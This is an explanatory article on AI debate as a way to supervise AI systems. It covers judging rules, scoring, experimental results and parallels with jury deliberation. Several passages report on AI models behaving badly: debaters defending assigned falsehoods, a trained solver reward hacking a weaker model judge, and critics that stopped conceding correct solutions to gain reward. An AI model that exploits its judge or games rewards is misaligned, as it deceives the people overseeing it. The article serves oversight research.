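# How to judge debates between AI systems: evidence first or verdict first, early polls, and single judges compared with juries

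## What does the judge do in an AI debate?

In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge decides between them. The judge is a person or another AI model, usually one weaker than the debaters. Researchers study debate because they hope it will let people supervise AI systems on work that people cannot check unaided.

Suppose two AI systems are debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice has to argue for Alaska and Bob for Bali. After Alice's opening argument, Bob replies that Bali is warmer, which sounds decisive. Alice answers that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for a trip abroad, and Bob responds that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. Alice has nothing to add, and the judge chooses Bali. The judge probably changed their mind several times, favouring Bali after Bob's first speech, Alaska after the passport objection,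 and then Bali again. A judge who decided early could have chosen either place.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei used a version of this example when they proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In their version, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. In most later experiments, the researchers assign one right answer and one wrong one, so they know which debater is defending the falsehood.

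### The 2018 proposal

Debate was proposed to address a limit of training models on human ratings. Developers shape a model's behaviour partly by asking people to rate its outputs and rewarding the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can recognise good work, even work they could not do themselves. For example, someone who could never program a robot to do a backflip can still tell whether the robot did one. The method fails once answers can contain flaws too subtle for the rater to notice. A second AI system could point out such flaws, but its criticism may be wrong, and the rater may need help to see that too. Irving and colleagues treated debate as the natural end of this chain of criticism, with the two systems challenging each other's arguments until the judge has enough information to decide.

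The judge's verdict rewards one debater at the other's expense. The systems improve by debating copies of themselves, much as programs have learned Go by playing against themselves. After training, the system can answer a question without holding a debate, so the verdict matters mainly as a training signal. If the judge accepts a bad argument, the harm goes beyond one wrong answer, because the debaters learn to make more arguments of that kind.

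AI debate depends on Irving and colleagues' premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this holds, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They presented it as an empirical claim, which could be true for some questions and judges and false for others.

Irving and colleagues' best argument that a weak judge might be enough is mathematical. For example, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, might debate how many primes there are below about a million, which is too many for the judge to count by hand. Alice states the total and the number in each half of the range. The judge can check that the two halves add up, so if the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too. Bob picks a half he says is wrong. Alice then splits that half in two, Bob picks again, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing over a single number, which the judge can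 test for primality. In general, with perfect play, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks one system's finished answer can settle only problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to verify. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and do not expect real systems to reach PSPACE.

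In the prime-counting debate, the debaters narrow their dispute to one point and the judge rules only on that point. In nearly all later experiments, the judge instead reads a whole transcript and picks the answer that seems better supported, which is much closer to what a juror does. The question of whether to review the evidence before forming a verdict arises mainly for this second kind of judging. Irving and colleagues anticipated that debate would have difficulty with judgements that combine several lines of weak evidence, as many real ones do, because a debate follows only one line. They suggested that one debater could summarise the evidence and the other could attack any part of the summary, but they were unsure whether this would work in general.

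They also worried that judges might be biased. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias, and a debater might be unable to argue a judge out of a false belief held from the start. They suggested a majority vote of several judges as one remedy. To test the method, they also proposed asking for the judge's opinion at several points in the debate. If each new speech still swings the judge to the other side near the end, the debate has not converged and the verdict depends on who spoke last.

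"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment that used images instead of language. Two systems, one honest and one lying, saw an image of a handwritten digit and argued for different digits. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge, a simple image classifier that saw only those pixels. Given six randomly chosen pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to one false digit at the outset, and 74.4% if it did not.

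### Forms of debate

Experiments with human judges answer different questions from experiments with model judges. Debate was proposed as a way for humans to supervise AI, but human time is expensive, so most of the large experiments use a weaker model in place of a human. Models could also do much of the judging in practice. Irving and colleagues expected developers to train models to predict human verdicts and to use them for most debates.

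What the judge can see matters even more. In a hidden-evidence debate, the debaters can read a source text, such as a short story, that the judge cannot. The judge learns about the text only from the speeches and the passages the debaters choose to quote. In other debates, the judge sees the whole problem but cannot reliably solve it. A hidden-evidence debate can help simply by revealing the right passage. When nothing is hidden, the debate has to help the judge reason, which is harder and closer to the situation the proposal was meant for.

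Speeches can be sequential, with each debater answering the last speech, or simultaneous, with both writing each round without seeing what the other is writing. Irving and colleagues suggested simultaneous speeches to remove any advantage from going first or second. It remains unclear whether speaking order gives much of an advantage. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two formats with model judges and found no significant difference in accuracy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) avoided sequential speeches because earlier work suggested that they favour the second speaker.

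The debaters' roles also vary. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses the proposer-critic form, in which one system offers a solution and the other may agree or disagree with it.

Researchers test whether the opponent adds anything by comparing debate with a condition that has no opponent. They usually use consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time, and the judge may ask it questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), a New York University experiment with mostly human debaters, introduced consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which a persuasive expert may be wrong and nobody objects. Consultancy is fairly easy to beat, since in half the sessions the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer. Researchers can also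 compare debate with a judge who answers without help, which is often harder to beat.

### The headline results of 2024

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran hidden-evidence debates about science-fiction stories. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. The debaters spoke simultaneously for three rounds, and a software tool marked which of their quotations really appeared in the story. Judges chose the right answer this often:

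| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A model that could read the story scored about 92%, so debate closed a good part of the gap for model judges. Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the speakers were, for instance by generating sixteen versions of a speech and keeping the most convincing one. The model judge became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. This is roughly what we would expect if lies are harder to defend when someone is there to attack them. Letting human judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy.

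The result is narrower than it may appear from the table, because the debaters' only advantage over the judge was having read the story, and the judge could rely on verified quotations. Without those quotations, as Khan and colleagues point out, the debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story.

Kenton and colleagues tested how far the finding extended, using only models as judges and nine sets of questions that included reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Debate beat consultancy throughout. On the hidden-evidence questions, every judge except the weakest did better with a debate than alone, although judges did better still when they could read the text themselves. On text questions where nothing was hidden, the advantage over judging alone mostly disappeared. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with a debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference,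 and both Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini Pro 1.5 did better alone. Gemini Pro 1.5, however, was judging debates between copies of itself, so it had no stronger system to learn from.

One comparison is more informative about training than the averages are. When a consultant argued for an answer it had chosen itself, judges were as easily convinced when the answer was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, judges accepted wrong answers less often, but this also led them to reject some correct answers.

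Results in 2026 are still mixed. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but most weaker model judges saw no comparable gain. Elasky and colleagues, whose model judges saw the whole problem, found a benefit in three of five pairings of debater and judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that rhetorical tricks moved human verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found that training by debate made a model less likely to exploit a weaker model judge, as long as the critic's speeches stayed short.

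### Why compare the judge with a jury?

Most of these experiments compared forms of debate and paid less attention to how the judge gets from the transcript to a verdict. Among the exceptions, Kenton and colleagues had some model judges reason step by step before answering, which either made no significant difference or lowered their accuracy, and Carro and colleagues compared single judges with panels that voted or deliberated. Much earlier, jury researchers took up the question of how to reach a verdict. Jurors have much the same task as a debate judge, since both hear two opposing sides present selected evidence on a matter they cannot investigate themselves. Irving and colleagues drew this comparison in 2018 and thought that knowing when legal argument succeeds or fails in reaching the truth would help in designing AI debates.

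Jury researchers distinguish two ways of deliberating. In evidence-first ("evidence-driven") deliberation, jurors review the evidence before anyone states a verdict. In verdict-first ("verdict-driven") deliberation, they start from a vote or a stated verdict and argue from there. Proskauer's *The Journey vs the Destination*, a law firm's article on deliberation styles, describes verdict-first jurors as working backwards from an initial vote to the most acceptable verdict. Juries deliberate in both ways, although American courts assume that jurors reserve judgement until they have weighed the conflicting facts.

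An initial vote of this kind is a straw poll, a non-binding vote or statement of preference taken before the final decision. The nearest equivalent for a judge who sits alone is to state a credence, the probability the judge gives to an answer, such as "70% Bali". The judge states a prior credence before the debate and running credences during it. A series of these credences shows how far each speech moved the judge and in which direction.

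The comparison is imperfect, especially when the judge is a model. The most obvious difference is that a jury is a group, while Carro and colleagues note that debate experiments before theirs used a single judge for each debate. When a jury takes a straw poll, jurors learn where the others stand and whether they are outnumbered. A lone judge who writes down a running credence learns nothing about anyone else's opinion. If writing it down harms the verdict, it must do so in some other way, perhaps by making the judge reluctant to back down. Evidence about whether early votes distort jury verdicts would therefore not show whether early credences distort a lone judge's.

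The other difference is that a debate experiment usually has a known right answer, while a trial usually does not. According to *Jury Decision Making*, a jury's verdict is generally judged by whether it was reasonable given the evidence and the law, and almost all verdicts meet that standard, because the clear cases settle or end in a plea bargain before trial. Its example is O. J. Simpson's acquittal, which many observers doubt was the best verdict but which was reasonable under a very high standard of proof. A study of real trials can show that one way of deliberating is more thorough, or leaves jurors more satisfied, without showing whether it produces fewer mistakes. In debate experiments, researchers can count mistakes directly, but only because they picked questions with known answers, whereas Irving and colleagues wanted debate for questions whose answers nobody knows.

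## What should the verdict report and reward?

A verdict in an AI debate reports which answer the judge thinks is right and, during training, also rewards one of the debaters. These two purposes can require different verdicts. Suppose Bob argues badly for Bali and Alice makes an ingenious case for Alaska, but the judge still leans slightly towards Bali at the end. The judge would pick Bob if the verdict is meant to report the answer more likely to be right, but Alice if it is meant to reward the better argument.

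Irving and colleagues left this partly open. Their sample instruction, "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing", rewards truth in what a debater says during the debate as well as in the answer. They expected the debaters' behaviour to depend heavily on such instructions, especially on how much the judge values making a good argument compared with exposing a bad one.

### Truth or argument quality

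The simplest rule is for the judge to name the answer that is probably true, but the debaters may learn very little from this. A judge who follows the rule gives no credit for an argument that didn't change their mind, however good it was. If Bob catches Alice in a false statement, the judge learns that Alice is unreliable but gets hardly any evidence that Bob's answer is correct, so Bob may earn nothing for catching it. Judges of high-school debates have a similar problem, which is one reason for them to score the arguments and set aside their own opinions on the motion.

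The prime-counting debate shows how this could stall training. The judge can't check either half of Alice's total, so splitting it is convincing only if the judge expects Bob to expose a false half. Until Bob learns to do that, Alice gets no reward for splitting the total and has no reason to learn to split it.

A more trusting judge may instead rely on who answered first. If training has gone well, debaters usually choose true answers. So if Alice answers first, she has probably taken the right answer, and Bob, who has to offer another, is probably wrong. The judge can then dismiss Bob's objections without reading them, and Alice no longer needs to answer them. Assigning the sides at random, as most experiments do, removes this problem because the judge can infer nothing from who answers first.

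The case against rewarding the better argument is that it may support the wrong answer. If ingenuity earns the same reward on either side, winning is evidence of skill but only weak evidence of truth. The obvious rules for scoring arguments also have loopholes. If every unanswered claim counts as true, the last speaker can win with a claim that nobody has time to answer. If the first debater to say something false loses, debaters are safest saying almost nothing. Alice could state her total for the primes, refuse to break it down and wait for Bob to make a false statement.

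As a compromise, the judge can give unchallenged claims some weight, depending on how much of the debate remained. If Bob left a claim alone with ten rounds still to go, the judge can presume it would have survived an attack, but if the debate was already over, his silence isn't evidence and the judge has to make a best guess. The judge still reports what is probably true, but counts the opponent's silence as evidence. This seems the most defensible of these rules, although it's unclear how strong that evidence can be, and it is weak until the debaters are good at spotting each other's errors.

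### Punishing exposed lies

Irving and colleagues proposed that the judge could depart from reporting the truth to punish a debater whose opponent has exposed a misleading statement, even if the verdict then fails to answer the original question. One exposed flaw is enough, so if Bob makes a moving argument for Bali and a weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, Alice should win even if the judge still finds the first argument moving. A debater who changed answers would also lose. If Alice responded to the case for Bali by switching to Hawaii, she would lose, however good Hawaii might be.

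This makes sense for perfect debaters, who would never need a misleading point to defend a true answer. Michael and colleagues relaxed the rule because their honest debaters could misread the story, and the judge couldn't always tell whether someone had lied. They asked judges to estimate which answer the question's writer had marked as correct, so that an exposed lie counted only as evidence. Judges still usually ruled heavily against a debater caught in an obvious lie. This sometimes went wrong, for example when the dishonest debater persuaded the judge that the honest one had lied.

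Michael and colleagues expect punishment to become more useful as debaters improve. That seems right, since a strong debater's false statement is less likely to be an accident. It suggests being lenient early in training and stricter later. Their own criterion is also limited, because outside an experiment there is no answer key to predict, and the right answer may depend on the judge's own aims, as it does when choosing a holiday.

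### A two-way verdict or a probability

A two-way verdict hides how sure the judge is. One judge may be 51% confident in Bali and another 99%, but both say "Bali". A judge who found the debate confusing still has to pick a side, and may reward a debater for what was only a guess. A judge who reports a credence can stay near 50%. Michael and colleagues prefer probabilities mainly for this reason. They argue that debate can remain useful even when it can't settle a question, as long as the judge doesn't become confidently wrong. This only works if the judge is well calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches the share of verdicts that are correct.

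Two-way verdicts also encourage gambling. Irving and colleagues compare this to the game of Go, in which a player who is behind may start a risky fight because a heavy defeat counts the same as a narrow one. A losing debater might search for a subtle argument that has a small chance of working, which would be useful, but it might also try a lie. If the judge instead gives a score between −1 and 1, the debater is penalized for gambles that worsen its average result. Irving and colleagues were unsure how to get such scores from people, but one way is to ask the judge for a credence.

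They also wanted the judge to reward a debater for admitting ignorance if the debater can defend the admission. For example, Alice could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank. To rebut her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. The right balance is hard to find, because debate becomes useless if "nobody can know" always wins.

### The logarithmic score

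Judges who report credences need a reason to report them honestly. Paying them in proportion to the credence they gave the right answer would not work, because a judge who believed something at 70% would do best by claiming 100%. Michael and colleagues used a logarithmic score instead:

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final credence in the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue for another round. A judge who is certain, right and asks for no extra rounds gets the best possible score, which is zero. A credence of 50% scores −1, and each further halving lowers the score by another point, down to minus infinity for a judge who is certain and wrong.

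Suppose the judge believes that Bali is the right answer with probability 70%. Leaving out the penalty for extra rounds, the judge can expect these scores:

| Reported credence in Bali | Score if Bali is right | Score if Alaska is right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 70% | −0.51 | −1.74 | −0.88 |
| 90% | −0.15 | −3.32 | −1.10 |

Exaggerating to 90% gains the judge 0.36 points if Bali is right but loses 1.58 if it is wrong. On average, the judge would do better to claim no opinion than to exaggerate this much. In general, a judge who believes probabilities q but reports p scores lower than if it had reported q, by an average of Σ q log₂(q/p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is zero when the report matches the belief and positive otherwise. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. The penalty for extra rounds doesn't affect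 the result, since it is the same whatever credence the judge reports.

The score rewards judges for reporting their true confidence, but it can't make that confidence well calibrated. An honest judge who feels 90% sure but is right 70% of the time will report 90% and average a score of −1.10. Michael and colleagues told judges the correct answer after each debate so that the judges could learn from such mistakes.

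The round penalty stops the judge from prolonging the debate until the debaters have revealed the whole story. Michael and colleagues chose 0.05 because a judge at 90% would still gain from another round that raised their confidence by only two percentage points. An undecided judge needs a larger shift, from 50% to about 63%, to offset the same penalty. Judges still often stopped too early, perhaps because reading another round was itself a burden.

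Each debater's score was the logarithm of the judge's final credence in that debater's answer. Debaters were not penalised for each round, because a penalty would have given a debater who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly. The debaters could also see the judge's running credences, which did not count towards the score. A judge who wanted a fuller argument from one side could therefore have misreported them without directly affecting the score, although Michael and colleagues say the judge had no reason to do so.

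### What theory asks of the judge

Theorists have tried to work out how good a judge has to be for the true answer to win. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, describe the world as a long list of features, only some of which bear on the question. The debaters know every feature. Each chooses an answer, then they take turns revealing one feature at a time. The judge starts with accurate probabilities, hears N features from each debater, and updates correctly after each one. The judge can also check one feature, which is enough to deter lies if the opponent will point them out. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins, and the margin is the difference between the two answers' distances from that belief. The judge reports what is probably true and gives no credit for how well the debaters argue.

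Debate can fail even with a judge this good. If the answer depends on at most N features, either debater can reveal them all and the judge will reach the right answer, but with even one more feature the error can be as large as possible. For example, a trip may be worth taking only if twenty conditions all hold. The debater in favour has to establish all twenty, while the opponent only has to avoid mentioning them. Other questions are unstable because each new fact can reverse the answer, so the judge either changes sides after every speech or stays at 50%. A debater can also stall by raising unlikely problems that take the opponent several speeches to rebut.

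Debate does better when each fact is independent evidence for one side. The judge can then add up the strength of the evidence, and each debater does best by presenting their strongest points. If they present the strongest first, the judge can safely stop once the trailing debater's remaining points are too weak to change the result. Kovařík and Carey also suggest a check for debates in general. If reversing the speaking order changes the debaters' rewards a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

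Unlike a real judge, the judge in Kovařík and Carey's model treats each fact as if it had turned up by chance and ignores why a debater chose to reveal it. It also changes its mind without difficulty. When a judge updates correctly, the final belief depends on which facts came out, but not on their order or on any credence the judge stated earlier. The model therefore can't show whether an early opinion would bias a real judge. They leave biased judges to future work, but suggest modelling one as a judge who starts with the wrong probabilities.

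More recent protocols require less of the judge. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the debaters narrow their dispute to one small claim for the judge to decide, as in the prime-counting debate. Alice must also state which of her smaller claims are true, because her main claim may hold even if some of them don't. Bob can also win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive, meaning that small errors in its parts would overturn it.

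For example, suppose everyone agrees that a claim is true if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of them really do, so Alice must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob can pick at random from the papers she counts in favour and have at least a one in four chance of finding an error. But if Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error could overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50. In that case Alice loses for making such a fragile argument.

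Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, provided that the procedure can be repeated enough times and the problem splits into sufficiently robust parts. The protocol largely avoids the choice between rewarding truth and rewarding argument quality, because its rules penalise fragile arguments and the judge only has to be truthful about one small claim. However, the proof takes the judge's answers to small questions as given.

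### Checking an agreed answer

Another proposal is to have the judge choose between sides only when the models fail to agree. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two models that have given different answers look for the crux of their disagreement, such as a disputed premise or reasoning step. After each exchange, each model either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. If they agree, the judge checks the agreed answer. If they still disagree when the turns run out, the judge chooses between them.

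On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. But Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are broadly honest and follow their instructions, and debate was meant for cases where we can't assume this. Their mathematical analysis also assumes that the judge will nearly always accept an answer on which the models agree. Under that assumption, accuracy depends mostly on the two models and very little on the judge, who will almost certainly accept a wrong answer if both models settle on it. The method looks promising for getting better answers from honest models, but it gives little protection against dishonest ones.

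### When the verdict is a training reward

Debaters in training can learn to exploit a judge's systematic mistakes, so the judge's reliability during training matters as well as its initial accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues measured this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward.) They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge stayed the same throughout and never saw the correct answers. In the ordinary condition, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was right. In the debate condition, the same model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong, and the judge read both the solution and the criticism.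 Training improved the model in both roles.

The judge voted eight times on each solution, and each debater's reward was its share of the votes. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. This turns a two-way verdict into a graded reward without asking the judge for a credence. But the share of votes isn't quite a credence, because it measures how consistently one model gives the same verdict, and a model can be consistently wrong.

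Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to track progress. They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is correct and 0 if the verdicts are no better than chance. Without a critic, the judge's reliability fell steadily while the solver's reward rose, so the solver increasingly earned rewards for wrong answers. With a critic, reliability held steady for much longer. The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

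A gain of two percentage points is modest. Kenton and colleagues give more weight to the finding that accuracy stayed near its peak with debate and declined without it. On questions with no known answers, nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and so when to stop training.

They also tested whether another round of debate could make up for a weaker judge. They turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words, so it could hardly solve the problems by itself. This judge stayed reliable for longer with a critic than without one, and longer still when the solver could reply to the critic. With the reply, training reached nearly the same accuracy as it had with the normal judge and no reply. In preliminary experiments, the reply did not help the normal judge. More debate seems to help mainly when the judge can't work out the answer alone.

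The reward also affected critics' behavior more than the instructions did. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws. Late in training, these critics rarely conceded and behaved just like critics told to attack, because a critic received a higher reward whenever the solver lost.

A further test bears on the worry that good arguments go unrewarded if they don't change the judge's verdict. This time the researchers used the correct answers to reward the critic for bringing the judge to the true verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic improved only slowly. When they instead rewarded the same model for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so accurately. The model learned to recognise the truth much more easily than to convince the judge of it, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or its verdicts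 were noisy.

Kenton and colleagues told the judge to rule on the final answer and disregard the quality of the reasoning, which also gave it more work. When the critic exposed a faulty step, the judge still had to work out whether the answer happened to be right, which is harder than confirming the fault. Ruling on the reasoning would be easier, but it would sometimes penalise a correct answer. In mathematics, the judge can at least try to derive the answer independently. It can't do that on questions about values or questions whose correct answer is ambiguous, and there a persuasive argument may be much harder to tell from a sound one.

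## Do juries decide better when they start from the evidence?

Juries that start from the evidence seem to discuss it more thoroughly than juries that start with a vote. It is much less clear whether they reach better verdicts, mainly because the juries researchers have studied chose for themselves how to begin.

The distinction between evidence-first and verdict-first deliberation comes from *Inside the Jury* (1983), by the social scientists Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington. They mainly wanted to know whether it matters how many jurors have to agree, because the US Supreme Court had recently let states accept criminal verdicts that some of the twelve jurors opposed. They identified the two styles in their recordings.

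### The murder-trial experiment

*Understanding the Jury with the Help of Social Science* (Saltzburg, 1985) reviews the book by Hastie and his co-authors and describes their experiment. They recruited people on jury duty in three Massachusetts counties and formed 69 mock juries of twelve. Every jury watched the same filmed re-enactment of a real murder trial. Each juror privately wrote down a preferred verdict before the jury deliberated on camera. A third of the juries had to be unanimous, a third needed ten votes and a third needed eight. The jurors had ballot papers but did not have to use them.

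In the film, Frank Johnson is on trial for stabbing Alan Caldwell outside a bar. Caldwell had threatened him with a razor that afternoon. Johnson returned in the evening with a knife in his pocket, and the two men went outside. A police officer testifies that Caldwell hit Johnson, who then stabbed him in the chest. Johnson says that Caldwell drew the razor and ran onto the knife, but the medical examiner found the razor closed in Caldwell's back pocket. The jury could choose first-degree murder (a planned killing), second-degree murder (malicious but unplanned), manslaughter (in the heat of the moment) or not guilty (self-defence).

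The juries reached these verdicts:

| Votes needed | First-degree murder | Second-degree murder | Manslaughter | No verdict | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 13 | 7 | 3 | 138 minutes |
| 10 | 5 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 103 minutes |
| 8 | 1 | 13 | 8 | 1 | 75 minutes |

No jury acquitted Johnson. Only about a quarter of the jurors had favoured second-degree murder beforehand, yet 39 of the 69 juries chose it, so the verdicts didn't simply reproduce the jurors' first opinions.

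Two coders went through the recordings and noted who spoke, when the jury voted and how accurately jurors described the evidence and the law. Verdict-first juries voted early and then argued as factions, each defending a verdict. Evidence-first juries went through the evidence more or less together and left voting and the possible verdicts until later. Juries that didn't have to be unanimous tended to vote sooner and were slightly more likely to be verdict-first.

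The experiment varied the number of votes needed for a verdict, so the differences in the table can't be attributed to deliberation style alone. A jury that needs only eight votes can stop while four people still disagree, whether it started from the evidence or the verdict. The same limitation applies to jurors' ratings of their own deliberations. Those on juries that didn't need unanimity rated their discussions as less careful and less serious, but the juries that needed ten votes were the most confident in their verdicts.

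The first-degree murder verdicts are the closest thing to a measure of mistakes in the experiment, because Hastie and his co-authors considered them clearly excessive. Only juries that could overrule a minority returned them. By chance, however, the juries that needed ten votes also began with the most jurors who favoured first-degree murder. To allow for this, the researchers compared juries that began with four to six such jurors. Among these, four of the ten juries that needed ten votes convicted Johnson of first-degree murder, and none of the five juries that had to be unanimous did. This is weak evidence, because if the voting rule made no difference, all four convictions would still have fallen among the juries that needed ten votes about 15% of the time.

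Saltzburg also doubted that anyone could say which verdict was right. The real trial had ended in a conviction for second-degree murder, which may have led the researchers to treat that as the correct answer. He thought a reasonable jury could have returned any of the four verdicts, and that second-degree murder might be common partly because unanimous juries have to compromise. If he is right, we can't use this experiment to tell which style produces fewer mistakes.

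### How the two kinds of session run

*Are Twelve Heads Better than One?* (Ellsworth, 1989) gives the most useful description of the two styles. Ellsworth showed a slightly shortened version of the film to eighteen mock juries in California and recorded the first hour of each deliberation. No jury reached a verdict in that time, so her results show how juries talk, not what they decide. Nine juries voted almost immediately. The other nine made at least 250 remarks without voting, and four of those did not vote at all during the hour.

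Evidence-first juries started by choosing a foreperson, usually a man who claimed to have experience. Then one juror raised a fact, a few others responded, and another changed the subject. Ellsworth compared this stage to a random walk, but the jurors kept returning to the important topics and got a little further each time.

For instance, most juries mentioned early on that the razor was in Caldwell's pocket, but dropped the subject without working out what it implied. Later, a juror might suggest that Caldwell had folded the razor and put it away by reflex after being stabbed, or that a passer-by had put it there. The others would eventually reject this as far-fetched and conclude that Caldwell had never drawn the razor in the final fight. Some juries then ruled out self-defence. A few asked the better question of whether Johnson could have *believed* that the razor was out. As the hour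 went on, the jurors spent less time on the facts and more on how the law applied to them.

Verdict-first juries also began by choosing a foreperson, but then voted by a show of hands, by secret ballot or by going round the table with each juror giving a brief reason. On average, before deliberation, about six jurors favoured manslaughter, two each favoured second-degree murder and acquittal, and one favoured first-degree murder. Jurors in the middle often asked those at the extremes to explain their views, usually starting with anyone who favoured a first-degree murder verdict. The discussion was slightly better organised, although these juries also raised issues, dropped them and came back to them later.

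The evidence-first juries talked more, mentioned more facts and spent more time on the important issues, but they did not spend more time on the law. Ellsworth thought that eighteen juries were generally too few for statistical tests, so these differences are best treated as observations about a small group of juries. The differences agree with what Hastie and his co-authors had reported.

The two kinds of session also had much in common. Disagreements came out almost at once whether or not the jury voted, and both kinds of jury moved from the facts towards the law. More importantly, every juror in both experiments had privately written down a verdict before the deliberation started, so the evidence-first juries only delayed announcing verdicts they had already formed. The results are therefore hard to apply to someone judging an AI debate alone, who has no one to announce a verdict to. That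 judge mainly needs to know whether to delay forming an opinion, which neither experiment tested.

### The story model

The best-known reason to expect the starting point to matter is Pennington and Hastie's story model, a theory of how jurors make sense of a trial. The encyclopedia entry *Jury* describes two earlier kinds of model. In "averaging" models, jurors weigh each piece of evidence and combine the results, while in "Bayesian" models they revise their opinion with each new piece. Both kinds had limited success in describing how jurors decide. The ideal judge in Kovařík and Carey's theory of AI debate is a Bayesian of this kind.

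In the story model, jurors turn the testimony into an account of what happened, with characters, motives and a plot. They also learn what each possible verdict means. They then choose the verdict that best fits their story and ask whether they are sure enough of it to meet the standard of proof. Jurors tend to forget or explain away facts that don't fit the story.

The same facts can support different stories. In one, Johnson goes home angry, arms himself and returns to settle the quarrel, which is first-degree murder. In another, he returns only after checking that Caldwell isn't there, Caldwell turns up and punches him, and he panics, which is closer to manslaughter. Johnson has a knife in his pocket in both stories, but in the first he brought it as a weapon, and in the second it is the fishing knife he often carries. Jurors who have settled on one story find it hard to imagine the other,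 and often don't notice how much of their own story is interpretation.

Jurors may not complete all of these stages properly. In *Some Steps Between Attitudes and Verdicts*, Ellsworth (2003) observed that jurors put most of their effort into understanding events, deciding whom to believe and relating the evidence to a verdict. They spent little time on what the verdicts meant in law or whether they were sure enough to convict. Many seemed to pick a stock theme, such as "nice guy panics and overreacts", and then choose a verdict based on how serious the crime seemed.

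This suggests why starting from a verdict could narrow the discussion. Jurors who begin with the evidence can mention a fact before anyone has taken a position that it might count against, and they can build a story together. If they begin with a vote, each juror has to defend a verdict and has a reason to tell only the story that leads to it. Saltzburg's summary is roughly that evidence-first juries tend to work towards a group story, while verdict-first juries develop individual stories and push for an early vote on them.

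If nobody votes to acquit Johnson, no juror needs to ask whether he reasonably but wrongly believed that the razor was out, although this could be his best defence. Ellsworth noticed in her 1989 experiment that juries sometimes skipped a major issue, particularly when at most one juror favoured the verdict it mattered for. But the makeup of the jury could cause this even without an early vote.

A first vote could instead help jurors hear different stories. In a jury with the average mix of opinions, an honest first vote would reveal supporters of all four verdicts, and the others would then ask the outliers for their stories. A jury that tries to build one story together might adopt the first plausible version without hearing a quiet juror's different one. The story model therefore gives us a reason to worry about verdict-first deliberation, but the effect could go either way, depending on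 whether the first vote makes jurors defend their stories or just share them.

It is also unclear how many stories a jury should consider. *Jury Decision Making*, a 2001 review of 206 studies, describes research by Holstein in which juries that considered more explanations of the defendant's behaviour took longer to agree and more often failed to agree. This may be the right result if the evidence is ambiguous, but it is a problem if someone has to give an answer.

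### Evidence from real juries

Researchers usually can't watch real juries deliberate, so they ask the jurors afterwards. Devine, Buddenbaum and colleagues (2007), in *Deliberation Quality*, surveyed jurors and legal professionals from 179 criminal trials in Indiana. They listed what jurors should do in a good deliberation, such as understand the instructions, review the evidence, hear from every juror, take an evidence-first approach and avoid factions. They then compared these practices with the verdicts.

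According to these reports, the juries did fairly well at understanding their instructions and reviewing the evidence, but less well at hearing from everyone systematically, starting from the evidence and avoiding factions. So a jury can vote early and still go through the evidence carefully afterwards, or at least remember doing so.

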